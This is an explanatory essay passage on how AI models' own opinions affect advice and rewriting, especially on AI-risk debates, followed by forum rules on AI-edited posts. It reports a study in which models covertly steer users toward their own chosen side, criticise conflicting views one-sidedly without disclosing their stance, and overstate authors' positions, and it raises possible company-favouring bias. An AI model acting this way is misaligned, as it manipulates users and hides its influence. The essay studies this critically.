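A model's behaviour also depends on whether someone asks it to argue a case or to help them think. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models. They first made each model choose a side. In separate conversations, they asked it to write the strongest argument for a stated view, or told it that the user leaned towards that view and wanted help thinking it through.

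Two AI judges scored each reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score favours the side the model had chosen. Each question produces two scores. One, *a*, is for a user who shares the model's side, and the other, *b*, is for a user who takes the opposite side:

model's influence = (a + b) / 2

user's influence = (a − b) / 2

Grok 4.6, for example, took the side against cancelling student debt. It scored +4 whether the user leaned for or against cancellation, so the model's influence was 4 and the user's was 0. A model that always argued the user's side would score +4 with one user and −4 with the other, so its influence would be 0 and the user's would be 4.

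When the task was to argue a stated view, the user's influence averaged 3.87 and the model's was close to zero. When the user wanted help thinking, all six models moved towards the side they had chosen in every subject area, including 20 questions about how far people should trust AI assistants. The models one-sidedly criticised the user's view in 46% of replies when it conflicted with their chosen side, and in 16% when it matched. 85% of the critical replies did not mention that the model had a view.

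The models differed sharply on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra mostly followed the user, Grok 4.6 pushed hardest towards its own side, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave no verdict in 89% of its replies. The study had no human ratings to check the AI judges against, and it used only one wording for each kind of request.

Pradhan and colleagues also examined the numbers that the three models with openly available weights compute internally while processing a request. A simple classifier trained on those numbers could detect whether the user's view matched the side the model had chosen, even when the reply did not show it. The researchers then shifted the numbers in the opposite direction while the models were giving advice, which reversed the replies in two of the three models. The same shift barely changed arguments written on request. The preference therefore seems to be present in both tasks but to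 affect only the advice.

Rewriting falls between the two tasks. "Write the strongest case for a pause on training larger models" closely resembles the first task, so a model should stay on the author's side. "Help me improve my post about a pause" leaves the model room to judge the content, and its own position might show in the edit. This is an inference, since Pradhan and colleagues did not give the models drafts to edit.

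A rewrite can also stay on the author's side but overstate how strongly the author holds the view. The models scored 3.87 out of 4, so they argued almost as strongly as the scale allows, as the request called for. An author who only leans towards a pause would get a text that demands one, much as moderate stances became strong ones in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

Pradhan and colleagues gave the models a full sentence stating the view to argue, while Liu and colleagues gave them a letter standing for "agree". This difference suggests that an author with an unusual or moderate position may do better to write it out, for example "I think we should phase out AI over twenty years, though I'm not certain", than to tell a model they mostly agree with a proposal. Nobody has tested whether this prevents reversals.

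### What nobody has tested directly

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political even-handedness in late 2025. Pradhan and colleagues write that in Anthropic's test a model argues each side of an issue, and in OpenAI's it answers slanted versions of the same question. They don't say whether either test covers AI policy.

Adding AI policy to a test like Anthropic's would probably not reveal much. All six models in the advice study could argue either side on request, but they all leaned towards their own side when advising. A model could also treat liberals and conservatives equally and still favour AI companies over their critics, because many people in both groups worry about AI.

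No published experiment appears to have examined what changes when models rewrite people's own arguments for and against the view that AI is dangerous. None of the 13 topics in the editing test by Tsirtsis and colleagues was about AI. The student essays on self-driving cars come closest, and a few of those became more favourable to the technology. But arguing that cars may not be able to drive themselves is very different from arguing that AI could cause human extinction.

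Claims that AI systems soften warnings about AI, or that they don't, are therefore inferences from how the systems behave on other tasks. That evidence also suggests opposing effects. A generally cheerful tone or a bias in favor of a company would weaken a warning, while the tendency to turn moderate views into strong ones would make a cautious warning sound more alarmed. A model could do both to the same text by removing the author's doubts about the danger and replacing a call for a pause with a call for sensible regulation.

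### What forums allow

People who argue about AI risk online have had to make rules without this evidence. In 2025, LessWrong barred first-time writers from submitting any AI-written text. Established users could use AI if they added significant value, checked the result and vouched for everything in it. As a rough guideline, they were expected to spend at least a minute per 50 words. They also had to leave out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand. AI text in a labelled, collapsible section was exempt if the post made sense without it.

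LessWrong's 2026 rules rely more on labels. Text that a model wrote or substantially revised now has to go in a marked block. A model's corrections to scattered sentences don't need a block, but several rewritten sentences in a row do. Software rejects posts that seem to contain too much AI text outside the blocks.

The main reason for the 2026 rules is that readers treat a post as testimony. Readers learn something about what an informed person expected when a researcher writes that a result surprised them, but not when a model added that sentence. In that case, the researcher may not remember whether they were surprised. Moderators have also found that people, including experienced users, are often wrong about whether they stand behind AI-edited text. This fits the experiments in which writers failed to notice an assistant's slant.

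The strongest objection is about fairness to people who write poorly or in a second language. In the discussion of the 2025 rules, one user described relying on Claude to "translate my thoughts into normal speak" and pointed to two of their comments in the same thread. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the other had 1. Two comments prove little, but the difficulty for such writers is real. Another user thought the rules allowed such comments if the author wrote the whole argument first and then checked Claude's version carefully. Under the 2026 rules, a rewrite that extensive would normally go in a marked block, and some readers say they would skip it, expecting low-quality text.

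Moderators have replied that the blocks are not a ban and that they designed them to be unobtrusive. They have also accepted light clean-up of dictated text, which helps people who speak more easily than they write. Other users defend strict rules, arguing that clear writing is one of the few quick signs of clear thinking and that this sign would stop being useful if AI polished everyone's prose. That is true for a reader with hundreds of posts to choose from, but readers who rely on this sign already misjudge people who think clearly in Portuguese and write awkwardly in English.

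The Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the same arguments about AI take place, is more permissive. A permissive rule makes it easier for such writers to take part, but leaves readers less sure whose judgement they are reading.

A rule that requires a label when a model has changed enough of a text can also miss the changes that matter most. If a model corrects the grammar of every sentence in a draft by someone writing in a second language, the draft might need a label even though its argument is intact. Deleting one "not" or one "probably" can change the argument but counts as light editing, and even a perfect detector of AI text would not find the deletion.

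Under the 2025 rules, writers also don't have to say which company's model they used, unless a post quotes AI output in order to discuss it. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers working on political topics use systems from more than one company, or none. This would help someone criticising a particular company, but it would help less against a bias that all the companies' models share. A writer who needs AI to produce readable English could instead post their rough draft, in whatever language they wrote it, below the AI version. Readers who doubted a sentence could then check it against the draft.
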